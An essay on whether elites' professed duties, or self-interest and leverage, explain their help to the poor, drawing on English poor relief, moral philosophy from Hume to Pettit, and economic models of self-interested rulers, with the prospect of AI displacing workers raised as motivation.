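# Whether the duties of elites can protect people who have no bargaining power

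## How duty differs from self-interest and leverage

Noblesse oblige, French for "nobility obliges", is the belief that privilege brings a duty to help and protect those below. Landowners, industrialists and, more recently, heads of technology companies have professed some version of it, and many have shared food, income or political rights with people poorer than themselves. It is harder to tell whether the belief protected anyone, because most of the people who received this help could also make trouble for those who gave it by stopping work, rioting or refusing to fight. It is therefore unclear whether the belief protects people who have nothing to withhold and no means to threaten.

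An English case shows how hard the motives are to separate. On 6 May 1795 the justices of Berkshire, landed gentlemen who served as magistrates, met at the Pelican Inn in Speenhamland to approve what the Berkshire Record Office (2011) describes as a minimum income for farm labourers. Bad harvests and war with France had pushed up the price of bread. The justices agreed, in resolutions reprinted in *The Industrial Revolution*, that the poor needed more help than usual. They declined to fix wages by law, but "very earnestly" asked farmers to raise pay in line with prices.

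They also adopted a scale, quoted in *The Speenhamland System*. When a gallon loaf (8lb 11oz) cost one shilling, every "poor and industrious man" was to have three shillings a week for himself and one shilling and sixpence for his wife and for each other member of his family. If the household earned less, the parish made up the difference from the poor rate, a local property tax. According to a table in The Peel Web's *The Speenhamland System 1795*, a couple with two children qualified for 7s. 6d. at that price and for 10s. 3d. when the loaf reached 1s. 6d. Those sums would buy seven and a half loaves at the lower price and a little under seven at the higher.

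Duty could explain this. *Paternalism, the Magistracy and Poor Relief in England, 1795–1834* (1979) recounts that conservatives of the period spoke of the gentry's "paternal responsibilities" and held that the ranks of society had obligations to one another. They worried that commercial self-interest would break the "chain of connexion" between rich and poor. They also valued these obligations as a means of keeping order, so their motive was not purely duty.

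Fear could also explain the elites' response. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) describes food riots in 1795, when crowds seized grain from middlemen and bakers while revolution was under way in France. This unrest gave local elites strong reasons to respond.

The need for workers could also motivate poor relief. The economic historian George Boyer argues that farmers who hired labour dominated most rural parishes and shaped poor relief to suit themselves. A grain farmer needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. If he laid men off in winter and the parish fed them, they would still be there in August, and shopkeepers and family farmers would have paid part of the cost.

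If Boyer's explanation is right, relief to able-bodied men should have been more common where farms grew grain than where they kept animals, and it was. In 1802–03 between 15 and 23 per cent of people in the grain-producing south received relief, against less than 10 per cent in the north. But the south was also poorer, and Boyer notes that another historian, Steven King, attributes the regional gap to different "welfare cultures". Block and Somers also distinguish the famine years, when parishes topped up the wages of men in work, from the years after 1813, when relief went mainly to men whom farmers had laid off for the season. The farmers' interest in a reserve of labour fits the later period well, but hunger and riots were more immediate causes of the meeting in May 1795.

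Nor does the end of the crisis help to tell duty from fear. Block and Somers report that spending fell almost at once when the price of wheat fell. A dutiful magistrate would have stopped paying because the hunger had passed, a frightened one because the riots had. (The scale was also less common than its fame suggests. In a sample of sixteen Berkshire parishes, none used it for the whole period up to 1834.)

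### Leverage and its forms

An elite consists of the people who control a society's government, armed force or main sources of wealth. Leverage, or bargaining power, is a group's ability to win better treatment by withholding something or making threats. People are powerless when they have little or no leverage of their own, whatever their moral claims. Self-interested sharing is giving to others because it benefits the giver, for example by preventing revolt or raising output. It can be as generous as giving from duty and feed people just as well, but the reason for it disappears when it no longer benefits the giver, while a duty to give can remain.

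Piven (2008) argues in *Can Power from Below Change the World?* that poor people can have leverage because the rich and powerful rely on the cooperation of those below, who can withdraw it. She calls this "interdependent power". In an interview with Global Dialogue, a sociology magazine, she points out that if maids and nannies stay at home, the lawyers and managers who employ them may not get to work either. Sociologists usually explain power by resources such as money, prestige and weapons, which lie mostly with the people at the top. Piven accepts that this explains most contests but not all of them, because people without such resources have sometimes forced large reforms.

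Work is the most familiar form of leverage, and workers can have it without a union or a strike. Block and Somers point out that even while English law banned trade unions, many farm labourers could walk to jobs in the next parish, so a farmer who cut wages risked losing his best men. Rulers face the same constraint as employers because they need officials to run the administration and workers to produce whatever the state spends.

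A government that relies on taxes similarly needs a population that earns something worth taxing, which gives it a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts. It also needs most people to pay without being forced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, stresses that states collect taxes and keep order largely through voluntary compliance. Both needs weaken in a rentier state, which relies mainly on income such as oil revenue.

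Military service constrains a ruler because soldiers have families and opinions. If a government badly mistreats the people it recruits from, the army may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A ruler who needs a large and willing army also has a reason to offer education and political rights in exchange.

Votes allow people to remove a government without violence, though their value depends on who has them. In the English parishes, only taxpayers elected the vestry, the body that administered relief. Boyer notes in an essay for Econlib that large property holders came to have up to six votes each. The labourers whose income was at stake had little say. Somebody must also enforce election results, which is one reason to doubt that votes would be enough once people have lost every other form of leverage.

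People's spending gives them some influence over what companies make and, indirectly through those companies, over a government that wants economic growth. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay about the incentives that AI may create, observes that people who stop earning also lose the power to direct the economy through what they buy.

People without wages or votes can still revolt when other forms of leverage have failed, and the threat of revolt is often enough to win concessions. Piven credits riots in late medieval cities with forcing the creation of early systems of poor relief. But revolt does not reliably make elites more generous. Boyer lists fear after the Captain Swing riots by English farm labourers in 1830–31 among the causes of the royal commission whose report led Parliament to restrict relief in 1834. Concessions may also shrink once the unrest ends, because a promise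 made under threat is hard to believe when the ruler will later gain by breaking it (economists call this the commitment problem).

People who expect AI to replace most workers and soldiers raise the question now because AI could weaken nearly all of these forms of leverage at once. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. *The Intelligence Curse* concludes, more harshly, that most people would be left to rely, at best, on the charity of the powerful.

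### Why past generosity is poor evidence

Between 1829 and 1854, about a quarter of Amsterdam's population received regular assistance each year, at least in winter. The historian Marco van Leeuwen's book *Logic of Charity*, reviewed by Boyer (2000), sets out what the elite stood to gain. Relief kept a reserve of casual labour in the city at low cost and made unrest less likely. It came with smallpox vaccination, which protected wealthy districts from epidemics that began in poor ones. Some donors also regarded giving as a religious duty on which their salvation depended.

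Van Leeuwen supports the labour explanation by pointing out that 51 per cent of the men newly registered with the Municipal Charity between 1830 and 1854 worked at the port, which employed only 16 per cent of the male labour force in 1859. Dockers would be overrepresented if charities wanted to keep them available for work, but also if charities simply gave to whoever was in need, because dock work was casual and badly paid. Boyer regrets that the book reports most of its figures only as totals or averages over long periods. If the elite were paying to keep a reserve of labour, spending on able-bodied men should have risen in slumps, and yearly figures could have shown whether it did.

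In most of the historical record, the recipients had both need and leverage, so duty and self-interest were both reasons to give the same gift. Such cases cannot show what duty does alone. They also cannot show that it does nothing, because a landowner who would have fed his labourers out of conscience looks the same from the outside as one who fed them to save his barns.

Better evidence would come from people who never had leverage, and English poor relief offers a hint of it. Through much of the seventeenth century the main recipients were orphans, widows with young children and the old. Boyer reports that real spending per head rose by 84 per cent between 1696 and the mid-eighteenth century, largely because pensions became more generous. A widow of seventy had no harvest labour to withhold, but she may have had sons and neighbours who did, and people with leverage sometimes use it for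 others who have none. Parishes were less kind to strangers, and used the Settlement Act of 1662 to keep out poor migrants, including single women and older workers.

Another useful kind of case is one in which a group loses leverage while the elite continues to profess the same duty. If help continues, duty is the more likely cause; if it stops, the help probably depended on leverage. It is hard to establish that the duty stayed the same, because an elite can keep a principle while reducing what it requires. The royal commission's report of 1834, written by Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, is an example. It called refusing relief to a person in danger of perishing "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind", but recommended that able-bodied people receive relief only in workhouses, under conditions worse than those of the lowest-paid labourer. Real spending per head fell by 43 per cent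 between 1831 and 1841. Boyer attributes the decline partly to the farmers' loss of political power, so this is not a clean test of what happens when the poor themselves lose leverage.

Experiments avoid part of the problem. A researcher can let some recipients punish a stingy giver and deny that power to others, while keeping the sums and instructions the same. The stakes are usually small and no participant has military power, but the comparison isolates the effect of leverage, which parish accounts cannot do.

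### Whether the duty exists, who believes in it, and what it changes

Arguments about noblesse oblige often confuse three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first, a moral question, is whether the powerful owe anything to people who cannot bargain with them. The history of what elites have done cannot settle this, because people often neglect real duties. The second, a psychological question, is whether elites believe they have such a duty. The third, a causal question that matters most to people without leverage, is whether this belief changes what elites do when acting on it goes against their interests.

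Elites talk as though they believe that privilege brings duties. The Prindle Institute's *Davos and the Ethics of Noblesse Oblige* finds this old idea in the speeches of the World Economic Forum, where organisers address political and business leaders as "trustees". The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie likewise called the rich man a "trustee for his poorer brethren". The institute adds that this duty is a social norm, which no court or agency enforces.

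Not all elites believe they have a duty to act, though. Reis (2010), in *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites*, used a survey and long interviews to test the sociologist Abram de Swaan's account of when elites will act against poverty. Members of the Brazilian elite agreed that poverty harmed the rich as well as the poor, and they thought that effective remedies existed, but they were not convinced that acting against it was their responsibility.

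Elites who believe they have a duty usually have other reasons to act on it too. *From Patrons to Plutocrats* (Klaas, 2025) draws on the economic historian Guido Alfani to describe how medieval and Renaissance societies tolerated great fortunes on the understanding that the rich would make them available in a crisis. Those who refused could expect the state or the church to force them. Amodei, writing about AI, appeals to both duty and self-interest within a few lines. He defends higher taxes on "basic moral grounds", then warns billionaires that if they do not support a good tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". If billionaires agreed with him, their agreement would not show whether duty or self-interest had persuaded them.

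Elites paid only part of the cost of poor relief. Van Leeuwen found that less than 40 per cent of the Amsterdam charities' income could have come from gifts by the elite and the middle classes. Much of the rest came from the charities' own property and from a city subsidy funded largely by taxes on food, so the poor paid for part of their own relief. In England, the occupiers of land paid the poor rate, not its owners. *Paternalism, the Magistracy and Poor Relief in England, 1795–1834* points out that the justices who ordered relief therefore paid less than their wealth would suggest, although heavy rates could eventually force them to lower their tenants' rents. Farmers had a more direct choice in 1795, when the justices asked them to raise their labourers' wages, but according to The Peel Web, the request had little success.

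## Moral arguments about what the powerful owe people who cannot bargain

### Justice as a bargain

Some philosophers think of justice as a set of rules that people follow because each of them gains when everyone follows them. A farmer leaves his neighbour's crops alone so that the neighbour will leave his alone. On this view, it is hard to see what the powerful could owe people whose cooperation they do not need and whose anger they have no reason to fear.

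In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among human beings but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever people wanted, and human kindness would be their only protection.

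The example belongs to a longer argument that justice exists only where it is useful. Hume argued that nobody would have invented property if everything were as plentiful as air, and that nobody blames a shipwreck survivor for grabbing whatever floats. The rules are also useless in the case of the weak creatures, because the strong would gain nothing by restraining themselves. Annette Baier's essay *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures, being rational, can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position, and that they lack only the power to make their resentment matter.

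Hume's real-world examples give little reason to trust kindness as a substitute for justice, since neither shows it protecting people who had nothing else. He wrote that Europeans imagined their superiority over "barbarous Indians" put them in this position, and threw off the restraints of humanity along with those of justice. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the alliance among men with their charm. If so, their charm gave them a form of leverage.

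In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) argues that Hume did not regard duties of humanity as weaker than duties of justice. Hume wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that a rich man has a moral obligation to give people in need part of what he can spare. The two kinds of duty differ in the feelings that cause them. Sympathy makes people disapprove directly of a father who neglects his children, whereas they disapprove of theft because they have come to value a rule that benefits everyone. Sugden adds that the law can enforce a duty of humanity, as it did with parish poor relief. Somebody with power must still want to pass and enforce such a law.

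The best-known modern version of the bargain is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier wanted to show that purely self-interested people would find it rational to accept moral limits on what they do. His bargainers know their own talents and possessions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each compares what she would concede with the most she could have hoped for, and the fair bargain is the one that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. A person's relative concession is

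(the most she could get − what she gets) ÷ (the most she could get − what she has without a bargain).

Suppose that a landowner working alone grows food worth 10, a labourer working alone grows food worth 2, and together they grow 20. Each would like all of the 8 that cooperation adds, but the largest concession either has to make is smallest when they split it equally, so the landowner ends with 14 and the labourer with 6. Now suppose that the landowner buys a machine and grows 20 without the labourer. If her help adds nothing to that, there is no gain to divide, and the landowner has no reason to bargain with her. She goes back to growing 2, or nothing if she has no land.

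Gauthier did bar people from starting the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off, a rule he called the Lockean proviso. The landowner therefore cannot rob the labourer first and negotiate afterwards. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, differences in natural ability would be enough to let some people dominate others again. In 2013 Gauthier dropped the bargaining model and compared each person's gain with the most she could have gained from cooperating. That does not help people if nobody gains by cooperating with them.

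Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality", in a sentence that Sugden quotes. To readers who found this intuitively wrong, he replied that intuitions could carry little weight if morality was to be part of rational choice. He also had a moral reason for keeping sympathy out of the foundations, because affection can lead people to put up with arrangements that exploit them. He had in mind cases like that of a daughter who gives up a life of her own to nurse a demanding parent.

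### The objection from vulnerability

According to one theory, justice consists of the rules self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) sets out the main difficulty with this theory, which critics call the Vulnerability Objection. Self-interested people would include another person only if doing so did not leave them worse off. Some people need more than they can ever produce, so the others would leave them out, and justice would require nothing on their behalf. Yet most people believe that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starve because they are ill or disabled, so critics conclude that the theory describes something other than justice.

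According to Eriksson, a person can be vulnerable in this sense because she cannot add to what others produce or because she cannot harm or inconvenience them. Someone in both positions has no leverage. But even a person who contributes can lose her place. If ten people share 100 units equally, each receives 10. If one of them produces only 5 of those units, the other nine gain by excluding her, because they can share the remaining 95 and receive about 10.6 each.

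Brian Barry contrasted justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality in *Theories of Justice* (1989) and a later book. He thought that agreements based on mutual advantage would also be unstable. If the terms reflect the balance of power, the stronger side has a reason to reopen them whenever the balance shifts in its favour. People included in the agreement today could therefore be excluded later without having done anything wrong.

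Allen Buchanan, in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), proposed that claims of justice rest on features of the person, such as her needs, whether or not she can help or hurt anyone. He also saw that the powerful partly decide who counts as useful. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's complaint that justice as reciprocity provides no way to judge the choice of a framework for cooperation, although this choice settles who can contribute. In Eriksson's example, a person who cannot walk is much less disabled where buildings have ramps instead of stairs. Self-interested builders would put in the ramps only if the extra work they got from her was worth more than the ramps cost.

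Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) traces the problem to a confusion between the people who draw up the principles and the people the principles are for. A child who cannot negotiate the principles can still be one of the people they are for. Nussbaum argues that human dignity requires every person to have a minimum of certain capabilities, including bodily health and some control over her surroundings. This approach removes the bargain, but it also gives up Gauthier's aim of finding reasons that would motivate someone who cared about nobody's dignity but his own.

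Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tried to answer the objection without giving up mutual advantage. He argued that critics wrongly assume a "Contribution Requirement", under which only contributors may share in what cooperation produces. He offered a game to show that self-interested people could do without this requirement, and Eriksson describes the version in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*. In each round, someone who has produced something meets another person. If the other person is active, the producer offers a share, and both get nothing if the recipient rejects it (an ultimatum game). If the other person is inactive, she must take what she is given (a dictator game). The roles change at random, so a producer in one round may be helpless in the next.

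A selfish producer would keep everything when he met an inactive person. Vanderschraaf's players prevent this by tracking reputations. Someone who gives an innocent person less than half becomes guilty, and others then offer him nothing and reject whatever he offers. Everyone who is sometimes inactive does better under this rule than under one that rewards only active people. Even a producer who meets only inactive people gains from sharing if she is inactive herself more than about 29 per cent of the time.

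Eriksson accepts the mathematics but thinks the game protects people who are temporarily helpless rather than those who always will be. The players share because any of them may be helpless next time. If they can identify a player who will always be helpless, they can agree to look after the temporarily ill and exclude her, and each of the others will have more. The threat of punishment does not solve this, because self-interested players would have no reason to set up a rule that punished them for excluding her. Eriksson notes that in practice it is usually easy to tell who has a severe and permanent disability.

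Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three objections to the theory: that it cannot protect vulnerable people, that it cannot guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. A single working example refutes the first, but Van Schoelandt concedes the second. The third is the one that matters for a person with no leverage, and Van Schoelandt leaves it to future research, including research on what makes inclusion more likely.

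Sugden describes how a custom of mutual aid might come to include people who cannot contribute. Before the welfare state, workers in some British communities held a collection when one of them fell ill, and a man who refused to pay lost his own claim to help. Suppose such a group includes a few people who can never pay. Self-interest would not have led anyone to make a deal with them. But once the custom exists, it is a small mental step from "everyone who is well should contribute" to "everyone who is well should contribute if they can". Each worker then has a selfish reason to help the people who cannot pay, because his workmates will punish him if he refuses.

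In this story, the helpless members depend on the workers as allies with leverage, since the workers can punish one another. The arrangement would be much less secure if the workers stopped needing each other's help, because losing good standing would no longer hurt a worker.

Philosophers have tried other ways to bring everyone into the bargain. One is compulsory insurance against disability, but people who know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premium as people who are already disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest that dependent people contribute by trusting others, which makes society more trusting. Eriksson replies that people without disabilities can be trusting too, and that some disabled people are not trusting. She is equally doubtful about protecting people through those who love them. Most parents love their children, but parents die, and a person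 who must make somebody feel loved in order to eat is easy to abuse.

### Theories on which weakness strengthens a claim

Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) argues that most of our duties to children, friends or patients arise because their interests depend heavily on what we do. People usually explain these duties by pointing to a promise or a relationship instead. On Goodin's account, a parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger's because her child has nobody else to turn to. Likewise, a person who can neither leave nor retaliate has a stronger claim on whoever controls her fate. Goodin is also wary of such dependence, because it invites exploitation when one person needs something and can get it only from another, who is free to withhold it. He therefore favours a welfare state that gives people entitlements over leaving them to private charity.

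Peter Singer reached a similar conclusion in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) without relying on any relationship. He argued that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if he ruins his clothes. Singer could find no moral reason why it should matter that a child is far away or that other people could also help. The duty does not depend on what the child might do in return, and it grows with the resources of the person who could help.

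The usual objection to Singer's principle is that it asks too much, since a comfortable person might have to keep giving until he was nearly as poor as the people he helped. Singer was willing to accept this, though he also offered a milder principle under which people may keep whatever is morally significant to them. The dispute matters less for the very rich, because a billionaire can give away most of his fortune without giving up anything that either version allows him to keep.

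John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance," nobody knows whether she will be strong or weak, so nobody can use a stronger position to get better terms. Rawls thought such people would adopt, among other rules, the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Suppose one arrangement gives everybody 10, another gives the worst-off 15 and the best-off 30, and a third gives the worst-off 12 and the best-off 100. The difference principle selects the second because the worst-off get the most under it. Rawls also wrote that dividing goods according to people's "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

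It is uncertain whether Rawls's theory covers people who cannot contribute. For simplicity, he assumed that all citizens were "fully cooperating members of society" throughout their lives, and set aside severe and permanent disability. Nussbaum considers this a fault that he could not fix without changing the theory. In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark (2009) argues more optimistically that Rawls's Kantian commitments support including people who cannot cooperate.

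None of these philosophers' arguments requires the powerful to gain anything. This makes them better suited than Gauthier's to people without leverage, but it also makes them depend on somebody being willing to listen.

### The duties that elites professed

Elites and their advisers rarely argued this way. They usually asked what conduct a ruler's or a rich man's position required of him, which is the core of noblesse oblige.

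The Chinese philosopher Mencius, who advised rulers in the fourth century BC, judged kings by the welfare of ordinary people. He praised King Wen, a founder of the Zhou dynasty, for attending first to widows, widowers, orphans and childless old people, because they had nobody to turn to. King Xuan of Qi had once seen a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. Mencius told him that he had pitied the ox because he had seen it and had not seen the sheep. He said the king's people were hungry because the king had not extended the same feeling to them, although he was able to.

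Mencius appealed to the king's interests as well as his pity. He promised the king that a humane government would attract farmers, merchants and officials from other states, and he held that overthrowing a tyrant was not the same as murdering a king. Other people would have to provide that reward or carry out that threat, because the widows and orphans could do neither.

The Christian theologian Thomas Aquinas taught in the thirteenth century that whatever the rich have beyond their needs is owed by natural law to the support of the poor. He also said that a person in desperate need who takes what he requires is not stealing. He thus recognized a right held by the poor themselves, which later paternalists seldom did.

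Thomas Carlyle's *Past and Present* (1843) attacked the idea that an employer owes his workers nothing once he has paid them. Carlyle wanted manufacturers to become "Captains of Industry", who would lead and look after their men as officers do. He told of a poor Irish widow in Edinburgh who went with her children from one charity to another and got no help. She died of typhus, which also killed seventeen of her neighbours. Carlyle argued that the disease proved she was their sister. This is a strange argument from a writer who despised self-interest, because it depends on a powerless woman being able to harm the people who turned her away.

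Benjamin Disraeli, later a Conservative prime minister, made the political case in his novel *Sybil* (1845), whose subtitle, *The Two Nations*, refers to the rich and the poor. Its aristocratic hero tells Sybil, the daughter of a campaigner for workers' votes, that the people can never be strong alone and that the aristocracy are their natural leaders. In this version of the doctrine, the weakness of the poor is a reason for the rich to rule them as well as help them.

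Andrew Carnegie applied the idea of elite duty to industrial fortunes in an 1889 essay that became known as "The Gospel of Wealth". He argued that a rich man should live modestly, provide moderately for his family, and treat the rest of his fortune as a trust fund for the community. He thought it a disgrace to die rich. But he distrusted handouts and preferred to fund libraries, universities and parks for people who would help themselves. He believed the wealthy would spend the money better on behalf of the poor than the poor would if they received it as wages. His plan offered little to the people with the least bargaining power, because somebody who is too ill or too hungry to read can't make much use of a library.

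Apart from Aquinas, these writers mostly let the giver decide what he owed and to whom. John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), thought this was the underlying problem. He described a "theory of dependence and protection", in which the higher classes should think for the poor and guide them like children, while the poor should work, be grateful and obey. Mill admitted that this was attractive. He thought that protecting people and being loyal to a protector had inspired some of the warmest feelings in human history, and he found a society held together only by money repulsive.

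Mill objected that no upper class had ever behaved in this way. Its admirers, he thought, had generalised from a few good individuals, whereas privileged classes as such had used their power for themselves and despised the people who worked for them. Improvement might reduce this selfishness, he wrote, but could not end it "until the power itself is withdrawn". Mill stated this as a general law without going through the cases, so his historical claim needs checking against the record. He was more specific about his own time, arguing that the law had replaced the armed protector and that the people who now needed protection mostly needed it from their supposed protectors, as police reports of violent husbands and parents showed.

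He also thought that paternalism would fail by its own standards. The gentry of southern England might keep some of their labourers' old deference a while longer if they offered high wages, constant work and guaranteed support and asked for nothing unpleasant in return. But he thought nobody could guarantee support for long without also compelling people to work, so the kindly landlord would end up enforcing a harsh Poor Law.

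Mill was confident that the poor could do without protectors because they had recently gained leverage. They could read newspapers, meet in factories, form unions, campaign for the vote, and take a train to a different employer. He said only that people who have, or can earn, an independent living need no protection beyond the law. His argument against relying on the kindness of the rich is therefore stronger than his alternative, at least for people who cannot earn a living, because they would depend on laws that other people make and enforce.

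### Whether accepting a duty moves people to act

Suppose a landowner sincerely accepts that he owes something to his former labourers, whom he no longer needs. Philosophers disagree about whether this must motivate him to act. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists hold that the judgement and the motive are separate, so a person could recognise his duty and have no motivation to fulfil it.

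Hume gave a classic argument for internalism in the *Treatise*. He observed that morality influences what people feel and do, and since he believed that reason alone could never move anyone, he concluded that moral judgements could not come from reason alone. Michael Smith added an argument from changes of mind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). When a friend persuades a voter that she ought to support the other party, she usually comes to want to support it. Internalists can easily explain why the motive follows the judgement. An externalist has to say that she already wanted to do whatever is right, and Smith found it odd to think that good people care more about rightness in the abstract than about the people they help.

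Externalists point to the amoralist, a person who knows that what he is doing is wrong and does not care. David Brink argued that because we can imagine such a person, the link between moral judgement and motive cannot be necessary. Depression is a more ordinary example, since a depressed man may still believe that he should visit his mother after he has lost any wish to. Internalists tend to reply either that the amoralist uses moral words without meaning them or, as Smith does, that the link holds only in people thinking rationally.

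Neither view gives people without bargaining power much security. An internalist can promise that the landowner has some motive to help, but not that it is stronger than his wish for a new house. The landowner can also get rid of his discomfort by changing his judgement, for instance by deciding that the labourers are idle or that somebody else is responsible for them. If externalists are right, he may feel no discomfort at all. But externalism also allows for motives that have little to do with the judgement, such as pride or fear of God. A donor who believes that his salvation depends on giving has a strong reason to help a beggar who can do nothing for him.

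A duty can therefore be real and still protect no one. If every passer-by leaves the child in Singer's pond, she drowns even though each of them owed her a rescue. For the landowner's duty to protect his labourers, he has to recognise it, accept that it covers them, and want to fulfil it more than he wants what he would have to give up. His heirs have to do the same. If he fails, the moral claim still gives other people, who may have some leverage over him, a reason to use that leverage on the labourers' behalf.

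### Dependence on a kind master

Philip Pettit thinks something is wrong even if the landowner does everything he should. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, or subjection to someone else's unchecked power to interfere. His standard example is a slave whose master is gentle and never gives him an unwelcome order. Pettit says this slave is unfree because he lives as he likes only with his master's permission, though anyone who thinks of freedom as being left alone has to call him largely free. The slave has to watch his master's moods and keep him happy, and he will probably avoid saying things that might annoy him.

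Pettit's remedy is to give the weaker party some control over the stronger, through laws, courts and the right to contest decisions. His test of whether this has worked is that people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. By that standard, people who depend on an elite's goodwill are dominated even if they are well fed, and ending that would take an enforceable right rather than more generosity.

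The obvious reply to Pettit is that a slave whose master never whips him has a far better life than one whose master whips him every week, and we can see this without a theory of freedom. Pettit can agree, since he does not claim that domination is the only evil. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer go further and argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, they would say, his slave has lost much less freedom than Pettit supposes.

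Thomas Simpson objects in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that any group strong enough to stop a master from abusing his power is also strong enough to abuse its own power, so a person rescued from one master remains at the mercy of her rescuers. If Simpson is right, nobody can escape domination completely, and people without leverage have to hope that those who could hurt them are well disposed or keep one another in check. Defenders of Pettit can answer that depending on one man's temper is still very different from depending on millions of people, who would have to organise before they could abuse their power.

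The value of kindness to a dependent person also depends on how long it lasts. A master can die, go bankrupt or change his mind. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, described in his 1845 *Narrative* how Sophia Auld received him warmly when he was a boy and began teaching him to read. She had never had a slave under her control before. Her husband told her to stop the lessons, and in time she became fiercer than he was about keeping books and newspapers from Douglass.

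## Models of why self-interested elites share

Economists and political scientists have modeled rulers who care only about their own income or about staying in power. In these models, rulers often still pay for schools, hand out money or give others the vote. If selfishness can explain that much sharing, only sharing beyond that amount is evidence of duty. Each model also includes a quantity that represents what ordinary people can offer or threaten. Setting this quantity to zero shows how a selfish elite would treat people without leverage.

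### Paying for what people produce

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he too lived by taking their property. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes all he can, and people who expect to lose everything produce little. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps out his rivals, can take a share every year. He collects more by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile, and he has a reason to prevent murder because it leaves him fewer people to tax. Olson compared him to a rancher who makes sure that his cattle have water.

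Suppose that this ruler takes a share t of national income, Y, and that income depends on G, the amount he spends on public goods such as order and health. He keeps tY(G) − G for himself. He therefore goes on spending until the last pound brings him exactly one more pound in tax:

t × Y′(G) = 1, or Y′(G) = 1/t,

where Y′(G) is the income that one more pound of spending adds. A ruler who takes a third of national income stops when the last pound adds three pounds to it. His subjects would gain from a further project that added two pounds for every pound spent, but he would get back only 67 pence, so he does not pay for it.

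Suppose that spending G on the population raises national income by 60√G. A ruler who takes a third of income, and wants to maximize his revenue net of this spending, will spend 100, which raises income by 600 and his revenue by 200. If machines do most of the work, so that the same spending on people raises income by only a tenth as much, he will spend 1. If output does not depend on the people at all, he will spend nothing on them. He will still pay for the ports and power stations that his machines need, and people who live nearby may benefit by accident.

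People who produce nothing also give a ruler less reason to exploit them. Olson points out that hunting and gathering bands had little incentive to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough to make guarding him worthwhile. But this gives little protection to people who need food from the elite or live on land it wants.

In Olson's argument, an autocrat raises taxes until a further increase would bring in no more money. A ruling majority stops sooner because its members also earn market incomes, which shrink when high taxes discourage production. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income would redistribute nothing to itself. But a majority that earned nothing would have no reason for restraint, and would tax the owners of wealth as heavily as an autocrat taxes his subjects. The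 vote would be worth more to people with no earnings than it is to workers, and the owners would have more reason to take it away.

Real autocrats probably do not calculate like this. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which describes Stalin or Mao poorly. Olson himself called the assumption of pure self-interest "much too simple" and thought the worst harms of autocracy came from rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory. Such a ruler might want a large population for his armies even if it produced little, or might starve a productive one to pursue another aim.

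Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that industrialists in nineteenth-century Europe supported public schools because their machines needed skilled workers. Early factories could manage without such workers. In England in 1841, only 4.9 per cent of male workers had jobs that strictly required literacy. By the late 1860s, manufacturers were asking the government to provide education. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee that manufacturers did not set up schools themselves because other firms would reap the benefit.

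In Galor and Moav's model, owners of capital can put a pound into machines or pay it in tax to support schools. While machines are scarce, another machine adds more to output than a better-educated worker does. As machines accumulate, each one adds less, and skill becomes the better investment. Owners start to support schools when the amount of capital per unit of labour exceeds

α ÷ ((1 − α)γ),

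where α is capital's share of national income, 1 − α is labour's share, and γ is the amount of skill that the first pound of schooling creates. Below this threshold they want to spend nothing on schools.

Galor and Moav hold labour's share of income fixed, but the threshold rises if that share falls. With γ equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5 when labour receives two-thirds of income, 9 when it receives a tenth, and 99 when it receives a hundredth. An economy that kept accumulating capital could still cross a high threshold, as long as production still required people. Galor and Moav note that workers and capitalists agree on the school tax only because the model limits how easily capital can replace skill. If capital could replace skill more easily, workers would want a higher tax than capitalists would. If machines could replace workers completely, adding machines would not make skilled workers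 more valuable, and capitalists would lose their reason to educate them.

### The threat of revolt and the commitment problem

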